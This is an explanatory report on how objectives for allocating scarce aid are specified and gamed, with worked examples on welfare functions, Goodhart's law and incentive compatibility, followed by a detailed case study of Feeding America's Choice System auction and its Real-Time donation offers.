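# Specifying objectives for AI that allocates scarce aid: evidence from food banks, organ exchange and humanitarian relief

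## What an allocation objective is and how participants can exploit it

An allocation objective is the quantity that a system for dividing scarce goods must maximise or minimise, together with the constraints on how it may do so. Food banks, organ transplant programmes and humanitarian agencies all need one, because each has less to give than people need. In 2026, 239 million people need humanitarian help, response plans target 135 million of them, and agencies concentrate on 87 million (Lilly and Pearson, 2026, *Hyper-Prioritisation No Longer Makes Sense. Here's Why*). Software increasingly makes part of the decision about whom to help, by predicting who would benefit most or searching for the plan with the best score. It needs a written objective to do this, whereas officials who divide aid by hand can leave their aims vague.

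### The parts of an allocation problem

Recipients are the people or households the aid should help. An intermediary, such as a food bank, hospital or camp administration, usually stands between them and the allocator. It has its own aims, like keeping its warehouse full or maintaining a good survival record. A budget limits the total aid available. Constraints rule out some allocations however well they score, such as giving a patient an incompatible kidney.

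*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) uses a very simple model of aid allocation. Each person has a welfare score between 0 and 1. Helping one person costs a fixed sum, so the budget determines how many people the allocator can help. Aid raises a person's score by a fixed amount, but no score can exceed 1, so aid to someone already near 1 is partly wasted. The objective is the sum of all the scores. An allocation's *regret* is the gap between the gain it brings and the largest gain possible with the same budget. If the allocator knows every score, the best policy is to help the people with the lowest scores first until the money runs out. Usually it does not know the scores, and in the more realistic versions of the model it must spend part of the aid budget to learn them.

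Nobody in that model has a reason to distort the answer. In practice, a camp manager knows how many people slept in the camp last night and how much flour is in the store, and head office does not. Economists call such facts private information. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns reports and actions into an allocation. Even an honest report usually concerns a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the designers care about, as when pounds of food stand in for the relief of hunger.

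### Three welfare functions

A welfare function turns the outcomes of all recipients into one number, so that an allocator can rank allocations. Write u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the levels that the n participants reach. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) defines three functions that recur throughout the subject:

- the total, or utilitarian welfare: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- the level of the worst-off, or egalitarian welfare: W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)
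- the product, or Nash welfare: W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

Different objectives can lead to opposite allocations, as in an example from *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026). There is one ventilator for two patients, one with a low chance of survival L and the other with a high chance H. The ventilator multiplies either patient's chance by the same factor γ. Maximising the sum of the two chances gives the ventilator to the stronger patient, because multiplying the larger chance by γ adds more to the sum. Maximising the lower of the two chances gives it to the weaker patient. Maximising their product gives no reason to choose either patient, since γL × H equals L × γH.

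Suppose twelve truckloads of food must be divided between two camps. Camp A has 3,600 people, and each truck feeds 300 of them. Camp B has 2,400 people, but each truck feeds only 100, perhaps because the road is long and much of the load goes on fuel and losses. An allocator who maximises the number of people fed sends every truck to A. One who prioritises the camp with the lower fraction of its people fed moves trucks to that camp until the two fractions are equal. One who maximises the product of the two fractions splits the trucks evenly.

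| Objective | Trucks to A and B | People fed at A and B | Total fed | Trucks to A and B if B reports 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people fed | 12 and 0 | 3,600 and 0 | 3,600 | 12 and 0 |
| Equal fraction fed | 4 and 8 | 1,200 and 800 | 2,000 | 2.4 and 9.6 |
| Largest product of fractions | 6 and 6 | 1,800 and 600 | 2,400 | 6 and 6 |

Calculation alone cannot determine which row is right. Feeding the most people leaves B with nothing, and feeding equal fractions leaves 1,600 people hungry whom the same trucks could have fed. An allocator can also give each recipient a welfare weight, which sets how much a gain to that person counts relative to the same gain to another (some theorists let the weights depend on scarcity). Here, maximizing the weighted total still sends every truck to A if a fed person at B counts for less than three times as much as a fed person at A, and sends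 every truck to B if that person counts for more than three times as much.

The three functions belong to one family, which *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) presents under the name α-fairness. For α other than 1, the allocator maximises the sum of uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α). For α = 1, it maximises the sum of the logarithms, which gives the same allocation as maximising the product. At α = 0 the formula is the plain total, and as α grows without limit it approaches the worst-off criterion. With each camp's fraction as its level uᵢ, α = 2 sends about 5 trucks to A and 7 to B, between the product's even split and the 4 and 8 that equalise the fractions. The designer's choice of α is therefore an ethical one, even if α looks like a technical parameter in an engineer's specification.

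### Which lies pay

Suppose B reports 4,800 people, twice its true number. Under the equal-fraction rule, its share rises from 8 trucks to 9.6. B then feeds 960 people, or 40 per cent of its true number, and A feeds 720, or 20 per cent. That is 160 more people fed in B than if it had reported honestly, and 480 fewer in A.

B's false headcount does not change the other two allocations. The number-fed rule depends on how many people a truck feeds, which the false headcount does not affect. The product is scale invariant, meaning that multiplying one participant's level by a constant multiplies every possible score by the same constant, so the best allocation stays the same. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists this property among the product's practical advantages. At other values of α the headcount does matter, and at α = ½ B would gain by *understating*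 its population.

Each rule has its own weakness, however. Under the number-fed rule, B gains by exaggerating how many people a truck can feed. If it claims that one truck feeds 400, the allocator fills B's reported need with six trucks and sends the other six to A, and the number of people actually fed drops from 3,600 to 2,400. Under the equal-fraction rule, B gains by understating how many people a truck can feed. If it claims that each truck feeds only 50, it gets 9.6 trucks, the same number it would get by doubling its reported headcount. The product rule treats each camp as one participant, so B can get eight trucks instead of six by registering as two camps of 1,200. A designer could prevent this by taking the product over individual people, but the trucks would then be split in proportion to population, with 7.2 for A and 4.8 for B, and B could again gain by inflating its headcount.

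Participants can gain by hiding supplies as well as by inflating their headcount. Suppose B has food in store for 600 people. If the allocator knows about the store and counts it, B gets six trucks under the equal-fraction rule and three under the product rule. If B hides the store, it gets eight trucks under the equal-fraction rule and six under the product rule. Hiding it therefore gains B two trucks under the equal-fraction rule and three under the product rule, even though the false headcount gained nothing under the product rule.

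### Gaming and honest adaptation

Participants game a rule when they change their reports or behaviour to do better under it without serving its purpose. They can misreport, for example by giving a false headcount. They can withhold something the allocator could have used, such as a fact, a stock of food or a patient. Or they can report everything correctly but change their conduct so that the measure looks good. English hospitals did this when the government judged emergency departments on whether they saw patients within four hours. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* reports Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's findings that hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances until managers were sure of meeting the limit, and cancelled operations elsewhere while officials were measuring performance. Some also put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, which is closer to misreporting.

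Honest adaptation needs a separate name. If every truck goes to A, some families from B will walk to A and register there under their own names. They are responding sensibly, and without deceiving anyone, to a rule that left them with nothing, so any fault lies in the objective. An allocator who treats their arrival as fraud will tighten identity checks when they should change the rule.

The two can be hard to tell apart from the figures alone. In 2018, Uganda's government and UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, recounted the country's refugees with fingerprints and iris scans. At the Imvepi settlement, the government's register showed 127,325 people and the recount found 53,856, a larger exaggeration than camp B's, according to a joint statement the Daily Monitor printed as *We found inflated refugee numbers but we know why*. The statement gave several partial explanations. Refugees in Uganda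 may move freely and many had left for towns, some had crossed back over the border, and some had registered two or three times while staff struggled with a mass influx. Nationally, UNHCR (2018) reported close to 1.1 million people verified out of 1.4 million, and it also listed movement and no-shows among the causes. The Guardian's *Uganda officials 'made up' 300,000 refugees and pocketed millions in UN funds* reported the same gap along with allegations that senior officials had inflated the figures and colluded with aid workers. Both accounts may be partly true. The gap of 300,000 is evidence of a bad count, but only an investigation of particular people could show how much of it was deliberate.

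### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975 that any pattern found in past data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. This means that a measure that tracks what people care about may stop doing so once rewards depend on it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's division of Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, each of which occurs in aid. Regressional Goodhart needs no bad faith. If an allocator picks the camps with the highest measured yield per truck, some will be on the list because of measurement error and will yield less than expected. A statistician can correct for this by discounting extreme readings. Extremal Goodhart occurs when hard optimisation pushes the system outside the range where the measure worked, as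 when pounds of flour are used to measure hunger relieved in a camp that already has a year's supply. Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal share a cause, so that raising the measure does nothing for the goal. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when somebody with other aims moves the measure on purpose, as with camp B's headcount.

How much damage follows depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, writing the goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the measure and ξ the discrepancy between them. In the weak form of the law, pushing M ever higher does nothing for G, while in the strong form it does harm, which is more likely when ξ has a long tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) tests for this by taking only the cases where M exceeds some threshold, raising the threshold,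 and checking whether the average of G climbs towards its maximum or sinks towards its minimum. For an aid agency, a register that is 5 per cent too high everywhere does little damage, but one in which one camp in a hundred is ten times too high is dangerous, because an optimiser looking for the largest reported need will pick that camp first. These models treat the discrepancy as random, but a participant who knows the rule can create a large one deliberately, so an agency has only limited protection even if large errors rarely occur by chance. Harm can also follow without any deceit, as a theorem about AI objectives that omit some of what people value shows.

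### Incentive compatibility

Designers can also look for rules that are incentive compatible, meaning that each participant does best by reporting the truth. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1972, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) explains it with the sale of a piano. Seller and buyer each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade halfway between. A seller who asks slightly more than the piano is worth to her loses only sales that would have gained her almost nothing, and she gets a better price on the rest. The buyer has a similar reason to bid low. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, in the best equilibrium under this rule the piano is sold only when it is worth at least ¼ more to the buyer than to the seller, so some sales that would benefit both never happen. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite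 proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation can capture all the gains from trade in such a case.

A warehouse that rations stock among shops faces a similar difficulty, and it resembles aid more closely than the piano example does. Gürbüz, who studies supply chains, compares three rules for dividing 100 units. Suppose two shops need 80 and 40, and order those amounts. The proportional rule fills the same fraction of each order, just as the equal-fraction rule does for camps, and gives them 67 and 33. The linear rule cuts both orders by the same amount and gives them 70 and 30. The uniform rule makes the deliveries as equal as possible without giving either shop more than it ordered, and gives them 60 and 40. If the smaller shop orders 60 instead, its delivery rises from 33 to 43 under the proportional rule and from 30 to 40 under the linear rule, so the shop gains by exaggerating.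 Under the uniform rule its delivery rises from 40 to 50, but it cannot sell the extra ten units.

Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that under the proportional and linear rules there may be no Nash equilibrium, meaning no set of orders that each shop would keep to if the others did. A shop can then justify any inflated order, however large. Under the uniform rule there is always exactly one equilibrium, in which every shop orders the amount it wants. In the laboratory experiment that Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz published in 2022 as *Ordering behavior and the impact of allocation mechanisms*, participants were much more truthful under the uniform rule, but even then they ordered their true demand only 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent under the other rules. Gürbüz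 adds that participants who distorted their orders under the proportional and linear rules did not profit from it.

*Capacity Choice and Allocation* proves, for a supplier and its retailers, that some allocation rules lead retailers to order honestly, but none of those rules maximises the retailers' total profit. The uniform rule, for example, fills the smaller shop's whole need but only three quarters of the larger one's, because it ignores how much the larger shop lacks. An aid agency might hesitate to use it for that reason.

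### Questions to ask of an objective

To understand how an objective works in practice, it helps to ask who chose it, what it left out, how participants responded, and what its designers then revised. The falling count of people in humanitarian need is a first example. After funding had fallen 30 per cent from its 2022 peak, a reform led by the UN relief chief, Tom Fletcher, narrowed the focus to the most acute needs. Planners now tend to count needs that follow a shock such as war or flood, and leave out those that come from long-standing structural problems. The official number of people in need fell from 339 million in 2023 to 239 million in 2026, although displacement and hunger grew. Lilly and Pearson attribute the fall partly to new methods of counting and partly to political pressure.

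Planners of humanitarian responses are supposed to set their targets by the severity of need, but they often set them by the money they expect, because they believe donors give more to a modest appeal. Lilly and Pearson found no statistical support for that belief. In countries from Chad to Somalia, changing the amount requested had little bearing on the amount received. They advocate overhauling the appeal system so that it reports need consistently, whatever donors may want to hear.

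## Feeding America's move from a queue to bidding with artificial currency

Feeding America is a charity that collects surplus food from manufacturers, distributors and shops across the United States and passes it to more than 200 regional food banks, which mostly supply local pantries and soup kitchens. In 2005 it stopped assigning truckloads through a queue and began auctioning them for an artificial currency called shares. Prendergast (2015), one of four University of Chicago academics who designed the change with food bank directors and the charity's staff, describes it in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*. Food banks got only about a fifth to a quarter of their food through this channel. Feeding America knew little about the rest, like an allocator who cannot see what a camp already has in store, although no food bank was trying to hide anything.

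### The queue and the goal factor

From the late 1980s, a food bank's place in the queue depended on its goal factor, a measure of its area's share of national need. The original formula added two fractions:

goal factor = (area's population ÷ US population) + (area's poor population ÷ US poor population)

A food bank's share of the national total is the average of its percentage of the country's people and its percentage of the country's poor. Multiplying that share by all the pounds to be distributed gives the food bank's *goal pounds*. A food bank serving 1 per cent of the country's people and 2 per cent of its poor has a share of 1.5 per cent, so if Feeding America distributes 200 million pounds in a year, the food bank's goal is 3 million. Staff compared what each food bank had been offered with its goal pounds, and offered the next load to the one furthest behind.

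The designers of the auction also rewrote this formula, because many people above the poverty line use food pantries. The new version sorts people into three groups by income and weights each group by how much it uses pantries and soup kitchens:

goal factor = (0.73 × P₁ + 0.22 × P₂ + 0.05 × P₃ in the area) ÷ (the same sum for the whole country)

Here P₁ is the number of people below the poverty line, P₂ the number between the line and 185 per cent of it, and P₃ the number above that. One person in the poorest group counts as much as 3.3 people in the middle group or nearly 15 in the richest. Suppose two areas have a million people each, the first with 10 per cent poor and 15 per cent in the middle group, and the second with 20 and 25 per cent. The new formula gives the second area 59 per cent more than the first. The old one would have given it 43 per cent more, if 13 per cent of the whole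 country is poor. The formula's three coefficients work like welfare weights, but they come from data on usage, so a group that needs food but rarely goes to a pantry gets less weight than its need warrants.

Neither formula accounts for the food a food bank gets elsewhere, the local cost of living, or a sudden shock such as a factory closure. The queue also treated all pounds alike, so a pound of potato chips counted the same as a pound of frozen chicken. Staff sometimes corrected for this by hand. For example, they might not give a food bank meat on its next turn if it had just received hamburgers. Food banks worried about how this discretion affected them.

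The problem with the queue was its objective, which was to give food banks an equal number of pounds for each unit of measured need. The queue met that objective almost perfectly. Prendergast (2016), in a later draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, found that between 2002 and 2004 a food bank with a 10 per cent higher goal factor received about 10 per cent more pounds.

### Why food banks accepted loads they did not need

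When a food bank's turn came, Feeding America called or emailed to offer it a load. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) reports that the food bank had four to six hours to say yes or no, and had to pay for transport if it accepted. Except for produce, a load it refused counted against its place in the queue just as an accepted one did. The rule existed to please donors, who wanted surplus food out of their warehouses quickly, to free space or for tax reasons.

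Under the queue, a food bank lost its turn whether it accepted or refused a load. Suppose one with room for one more truck was offered potato chips. It would compare the chips with getting nothing, and reasonably take them if they were worth more than the transport and the space. If it could have refused and kept its turn, it would often have waited for a better offer. The chips might take up space that could have held chicken a week later. They also never reached food banks further down the queue, one of which might have had a better use for them. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann estimates by simulation that food banks were about three times as willing to accept any given load under the queue as under the auction.

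Feeding America still offered some food banks loads they had no use for. When the designers met, they kept returning to the example of the Idaho food bank, which was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them. Staff could often guess that an offer was pointless, such as tinned fruit in North Carolina for a food bank in California, but they usually kept to the rules to avoid the appearance of favouritism. Each refusal took hours, and a load could be offered to only about ten food banks before it went back to the donor.

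### How the auction works

Selling the food for real money would have shown what each food bank wanted, but it would also have favoured those that were good at raising funds. Food banks in the poorest areas may be the least able to do so. With an artificial currency, Feeding America can set budgets by need and still let prices guide the food banks' choices. Several food bank directors disliked the idea at first. One of them, John Arnold of Western Michigan, told Prendergast: "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The group met for more than a year, and the food banks then approved its proposal by a large majority.

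The resulting Choice System runs as follows:

1. Feeding America gives each food bank an opening balance of shares in proportion to its goal factor. Shares buy nothing outside the auction. They neither expire nor earn interest, but a food bank that has saved 200,000 receives no more.
2. Staff post each load on a website at least two hours before bidding closes, with its contents, weight, location and any deadline for collection. Bidders can look up past prices for similar loads.
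3. Food banks submit sealed bids. Bidding closes at noon and at 4 pm, Monday to Friday.
4. The highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. If two food banks tie, the one with the higher goal factor wins. The winner collects the load at its own expense, and unsold loads return for further bidding.
5. At midnight Feeding America hands out all the shares spent that day, again in proportion to goal factor.

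If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, a food bank whose goal factor is 2 per cent of the national total gets 200 shares that night, whether or not it bought anything. A food bank outbid by Los Angeles for a load of chicken therefore receives part of what Los Angeles paid. Prendergast recalls that this point did much to win over directors who feared large food banks would take all the best food.

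Prendergast argued for a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid and has less reason to bid strategically. The other designers thought "you pay what you bid" was easier to understand, and Feeding America adopted that rule. The designers also wanted prices to stay steady over the years so that newcomers could judge a sensible bid, so Feeding America adjusts the number of shares each year to the pounds of food on offer. They expected an average price of one share per pound, but the actual average was 0.17, though food banks adapted quickly.

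The case for the auction in theory rests on what it does about hidden supplies. In Prendergast's 2016 model, D is the average amount of a staple food per client that food banks get from local sources. A particular food bank gets μ × D, with μ below 1 if it is "food poor" and above 1 if it is "food rich". Feeding America has Q/n per client to add on average. The most efficient plan gives each food bank

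q = (1 − μ) × D + Q/n

so that all clients end up with the same total. If D is 10 pounds and Q/n is 4, a food bank with μ = 0.8 should get 6 pounds and one with μ = 1.2 should get 2, which brings both to 14. A planner who simply asked food banks for their μ would invite the rich ones to understate it. To keep them honest, the planner would have to compensate them with more of the scarce foods that everyone can always use, such as cereal. Prendergast proves that the auction can reach this outcome without asking, if every food bank has the same number of shares per client. The food rich leave the staples alone and spend their shares on cereal.

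The proof assumes that no bidder can influence prices. Altmann counts an average of only 2.8 bids per load, despite there being about 210 food banks, which casts some doubt on that assumption. Prendergast answers that a food bank that loses one load can bid on a similar one or wait a week, which limits any bidder's power over the price.

### The safeguards and whether food banks needed them

The designers mostly discussed fairness, particularly the fear that large food banks would do better than small ones run by a few people. The table combines figures from Prendergast's accounts.

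| Feature | What the designers feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, with loads posted two hours ahead | Large food banks could assign someone to watch the site and outbid others at the last moment | Sealed bids rule this out, so nobody knows how common it would have been |
| Bidding by Feeding America on a food bank's behalf | Small food banks would find online bidding intimidating and drop out | Food banks used it only for cover during absences |
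| Credit | Small food banks could never afford the most popular loads | About 4 per cent of winning bids used credit in the first 18 months, and about 11 per cent in 2008–2011 |
| Joint bids | Small food banks could not use a whole truckload | 1.2 to 2 per cent of winning bids, but half the wins of the five heaviest users |
| Negative prices | Staff would go on pressing food banks to take unwanted loads | 11 per cent of loads in the first two years, 5 per cent in 2010–2011, 25 per cent in 2014 |
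| 10 per cent tax on resale | Food-rich areas would keep their advantage | Resales made up about 5 per cent of loads |
| Fairness and Equity Committee | The goal factor would miss disasters, plant closures and other hardship | It had never met by 2015 |

Only food banks with a goal factor below the median can borrow shares. They pay no interest, but at least half of their nightly shares go towards the debt, and they cannot borrow again until they have repaid it. Food banks used credit as the designers intended, to buy expensive loads, which cost 4.7 times as much per pound as loads bought without credit.

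Negative prices let a food bank ask for up to 2,000 shares in return for taking a load, and the food bank that asks for the fewest wins. At first Feeding America allowed such bids only from a load's second day, so that small food banks that checked the site less often would not miss out. It later dropped the delay because the worry had faded. In the 2017 article, whose data end in 2011, Prendergast took the fall to 5 per cent as a sign that keeping donors happy caused little distortion. Later figures do not support this. In Altmann's data for 2014 to 2017, 34 per cent of loads went for zero shares or less, and 10 per cent went at the limit. When nobody bids even at the limit, Feeding America either turns the donation down or goes back to pressing food banks to take it.

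The tax on resale was a compromise over how to account for food richness, which the designers found the hardest problem. They considered adjusting the goal factor for the presence of large food companies in an area, but someone could always name an exception, such as a food bank next to a major distributor that received little from it. They decided instead that a food bank with food to sell probably had more than enough, and taxed the sale at 10 per cent. The seller keeps the rest of the winning bid, which gives it a reason to offer stock that Feeding America cannot see. Points that reward hospitals for entering patients and donors in a kidney exchange use the same idea. The tax weakens that incentive. Altmann observes that the food banks that depend most on the auction almost never sell, and blames the tax and the extra transport costs. Some food banks also thought it unfriendly to sell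 what they could give to a neighbour.

The Fairness and Equity Committee could raise a food bank's goal factor by up to 50 per cent for up to three years. Prendergast wrote in 2017 that no food bank had ever applied to it, and attributes this to satisfaction with the auction. Altmann, however, infers that food banks probably do ask the committee for more. A few food banks' spending did not match their calculated goal factors, and the largest mismatch was at one in a known food desert, an area with little access to fresh food. This evidence is indirect because Altmann had to reconstruct the goal factors from public data.

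### Strategic bidding without documented gaming

Neither Prendergast's accounts nor Altmann's studies document a case of food banks gaming the auction. Prendergast does report that some food banks learned to bid slightly more than zero for unpopular loads, to beat rivals who bid zero. This is ordinary bidding, and it moves the food to a food bank willing to spend some of its artificial currency on it.

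The design gives food banks little to misreport. Budgets depend on population and poverty figures that a food bank cannot alter, and Feeding America does not ask what is in its warehouse. The directors also refused to let past purchases affect future budgets. This stopped Feeding America from learning which food banks were food rich, but it meant that no food bank could get a larger budget by imitating the purchases of a food-poor one.

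Food banks could still exploit the system in two ways. One could take an unwanted load for the bonus shares and let the food rot. Altmann thinks concern for donors prevents this, because throwing away good food sends them a bad signal. Food banks could also agree not to bid against one another, which would fit the low number of bids and the many negative prices. Altmann calls collusion highly unlikely because it would hurt other food banks and most managers are extremely public-spirited. That may well be right, but it relies on a judgement of character, and Altmann did not test for collusion.

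### What changed after 2005

The prices soon showed how wrong it had been to count every pound of food alike. Across some 65,000 auctions between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of produce. Many food banks already had plenty of produce from local sources, so the low price reflected how little one more truckload added, not a belief that produce was worthless.

Food banks also chose very different amounts. A food bank with a 10 per cent higher goal factor had received 10 per cent more pounds under the queue, but now received only 4.3 per cent more. Larger food banks bought more expensive food and left some of their shares unspent, which lowered the price of staples for everyone else. Arnold, the sceptical director, became an enthusiastic buyer of large quantities of cheap food. Prendergast (2022), in the published version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*,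 reports that small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. This distribution fails the queue's objective of equal pounds for equal need. It counts as a success only if large food banks had more food from elsewhere, which Prendergast infers from what they bought, without having seen their stocks.

The 2022 article estimates that this reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year, and that collecting food from closer locations saved another $16 million. Since shares have no dollar value, Prendergast used estimates of trucking costs to convert them into dollars. The 2016 draft instead measured the gain against all the food that food banks handled, about 3 billion pounds, and put it at 8.89 per cent. That is some 260 million pounds a year, nearly as much as the auction distributed.

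Prendergast's accounts differ on where the gain comes from. The 2016 draft attributes more than 80 per cent of it to permanent differences between food banks, whereas the 2017 article, which looks at purchases over two-month periods, attributes much of it to temporary rebalancing. This matters for anyone thinking of improving a queue instead of replacing it, because a planner could in time learn that a food bank always has plenty of dairy, but not that its refrigerators happen to be full this week.

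Donations also rose, by more than 100 million pounds a year according to the 2022 article. The evidence that the auction caused the rise is the timing. In its first seven months the auction handled 192 million pounds, compared with about 140 million in the same part of a normal year. Feeding America could accept loads it had once feared it could not place, and food banks began selling their own surplus. But there was no comparison group, and Prendergast concedes that some of the extra food would have reached charities anyway. The increase also shrank later. The total peaked at 359 million pounds in 2008 and had fallen to 291 million by 2012. Prendergast puts the level before the auction at 200 to 220 million in some accounts and 250 million in another.

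### Altmann's simulation of the queue

Prendergast helped design the system, so an evaluation by someone else is valuable. Altmann used data from 26,617 auctions held between January 2014 and October 2017, including losing bids, and estimated preferences separately for each of the 90 food banks that won at least 50 loads.

Altmann could not see the food banks' stocks either, and had to infer them from their bidding. After winning a load, a food bank is 35 per cent less likely to bid on the same type of food over the following days, then gradually resumes. Its bidding on other types hardly changes, so a shortage of shares cannot be the main reason. In the model, a food bank that stops bidding on cereal without having won any has probably received some from a local donor. Changes in stocks account for 93 per cent of the variation in bidding not explained by the model's other factors, which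 supports the view that much of the value of choice comes from letting food banks correct temporary imbalances in their stocks.

Altmann used these estimates to simulate the old queue and several other rules. Welfare is scaled so that 0 means Feeding America distributes nothing and 320, the daily supply in tons, is the welfare the Choice System achieves. Each food bank's gains are weighted in proportion to its goal factor.

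| Rule | Welfare | Tons placed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Choice System | 320 | 300 |
| Auctions held one load at a time | 270 | 295 |
| Queue in which every food bank can get an offer | 232 | 303 |
| Old queue, with about ten offers per load | 215 | 227 |
| Offer to the nearest food bank only | 64 | 62 |
| Random assignment with almost no right to refuse | −383 | 320 |

By Altmann's figures, welfare is about 49 per cent higher under the Choice System than under the queue. Altmann describes it as 32.7 per cent higher, but that is the gap of 105 as a share of the Choice System's level, not the queue's. On average, 87.9 per cent of food banks are better off under the Choice System. Those that are worse off tend to have below-average goal factors, and seem to have done well under the queue by accepting almost anything that others refused.

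The intermediate rules show where the gain comes from. Giving every food bank a chance at each load adds 17 points, or 16 per cent of the gap. Auctioning the loads one by one adds 38, or 36 per cent, because bids signal how much each food bank wants a load. Batching the day's loads into a single auction adds the last 50, or 48 per cent, because a food bank that can see the whole day's supply can avoid filling its shelves with cereal in the morning and having no room for something it needs more in the afternoon. The margins of error are wide, 4 to 66 points for signalling and 16 to 83 for batching, so it is uncertain which adds more. Altmann also could not simulate batching without bids, and doing so might have divided the gain differently.

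Pounds delivered are a poor proxy for welfare. The queue with unlimited offers places slightly more food than the Choice System but produces much less welfare. Random assignment places every ton, but in nearly every simulation it leaves all the food banks worse off than if Feeding America did not exist, because they have to collect and store food they cannot use.

In an earlier version of the study, *Choice, Welfare, and Market Design*, Altmann estimated a gain of 17.1 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the two versions use different measures for their headline figures. The 17.1 per cent figure weights all food banks' gains equally, and the equivalent in the current version is 27 per cent. When gains are weighted by goal factor, the estimate rises from 22.9 per cent in the earlier version to 32.7 per cent in the current one. The model also now allows food banks with high stocks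 to give out more and ask local donors for less, which Altmann says raises the estimated benefit of choice. The current version also leaves out produce, but Altmann says this makes very little difference.

The zero point for measuring welfare also changed, from random assignment in the earlier version to no distribution at all in the current one. If the current results were measured from random assignment, the gain would be only about 13 per cent unweighted and 15 per cent weighted, assuming that the two versions simulate random assignment in much the same way. The finding that the auction beats the queue holds under all these changes, but the size of the percentage gain depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

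### Food banks' choices and recipients' hunger

All these estimates infer value from what food banks choose, but those choices also reflect a food bank's storage space, its trucks and its director's priorities. None of the studies measured whether clients were less hungry or better nourished. Soft drinks are among the cheapest items at auction because they are heavy to transport and have little nutritional value, yet Prendergast notes that clients often value them highly. Some food banks concentrate on nutrition and others on volume, and the auction supplies both without showing which is better for clients.

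Adding up the gains of different food banks also requires a judgement about what a share is worth to each. Altmann estimates that this value differs by a factor of four between food banks and is only weakly related to the goal factor. If so, the budgets do not put shares where they do the most good. The estimate is fragile because it depends on assuming that unexplained differences in how much a food bank values particular loads are equally large everywhere, and Altmann acknowledges in the earlier version that the data do not determine it well.

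Produce fitted the auction badly from the start. It spoils quickly, while a sale takes at least a day and transport takes longer. In the first seven months 83 per cent of produce loads sold for zero shares. Feeding America did not allow negative prices for it, because there was so much produce that average prices might have fallen below zero on some days, and the midnight redistribution would then have *reduced* everyone's balance. By August 2015 it had decided to move produce to a separate platform and give it to whichever food bank could collect it fastest. Altmann describes the outcome a little differently, saying that most of it went to one or two urban food banks that had been taking nearly all of it anyway. (For donations at short notice, Feeding America also has a tool that makes offers directly to local agencies.)

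In late 2025 a federal government shutdown disrupted programmes that normally supply families with baby formula, and food banks competed for what they could find. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* followed Daryle Bascom, chief operations officer of a food bank in central Missouri, who wanted a truckload of formula. It went to a food bank in New York for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account. Bascom won a load of snacks that day for 3,000. Baby food had been one of the cheaper categories between 2005 and 2011, so the price reflected the emergency in a way the goal factor could not.

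It is harder to say whether the formula went where infants needed it most. A food bank with ten times the clients has roughly ten times the shares to spend, but a truckload is the same size for everyone, so it can outbid a smaller food bank whose clients are just as desperate. Credit and joint bids exist to offset this advantage, but they have a drawback. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* reports that Bascom knew spending everything at once would keep the food bank out of other auctions for a while. Under the system's rules, the 40,000 shares went back to all the food banks that midnight, including Missouri's. This compensates the losing bidders only if they can buy something else that serves the same purpose, and Prendergast's 2015 draft named baby food as an example of a food without close substitutes.

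## Feeding America's offers of short-notice donations to local agencies

Feeding America auctions truckloads of food to its food banks, but a shop with a few boxes of unsold sandwiches cannot wait for a bidding deadline. For irregular donations like these, the charity uses Real-Time, a tool in its online platform MealConnect. Real-Time finds a local agency, such as a food pantry or church, to collect the food and hand it out. In *Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They're Needed Most*, Levitt (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of these donations were going to waste. Some agencies also received more than others, although Feeding America was trying to be fair.

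### How Real-Time made its offers

A donor posts the food on MealConnect. The regional food bank approves the donation and offers it to a group of pantries it has vetted, as Feeding America Eastern Wisconsin, one such food bank, explains to donors. Real-Time gave the food bank a list of agencies, ranked by distance, responsiveness and other factors. The first agency on the list had 90 minutes to answer. If it refused or did not answer, the next agency had 90 minutes. After four agencies had failed to accept, which could take six hours, Real-Time counted the donation as lost and made no more offers.

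A loss of one donation in four suggests that agencies accepted fairly few offers. If every offer had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 30 per cent, since the probability of four offers all failing would then be 0.7⁴, or about 0.24.

Accepting and collecting a donation also takes work. Feeding America Eastern Wisconsin's *Real-Time Donation Agency Manual* (2025) tells agencies to expect an email, phone call or text. Someone at the agency must then log in, check the weight and storage requirements, and press "Accept". Someone must also get to the donor within the pickup window, bring boxes or bags, and afterwards enter a receipt with the actual weight.

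### Response rate as a proxy for need

Feeding America wanted to avoid waste, so its system made more offers to the agencies most likely to accept. This favored well-staffed agencies, although nobody at the charity had decided that they deserved more food. In effect, the objective was to place each donation quickly, regardless of need. MealConnect's *How It Works* tells donors that offers depend on agencies' "capacity and availability".

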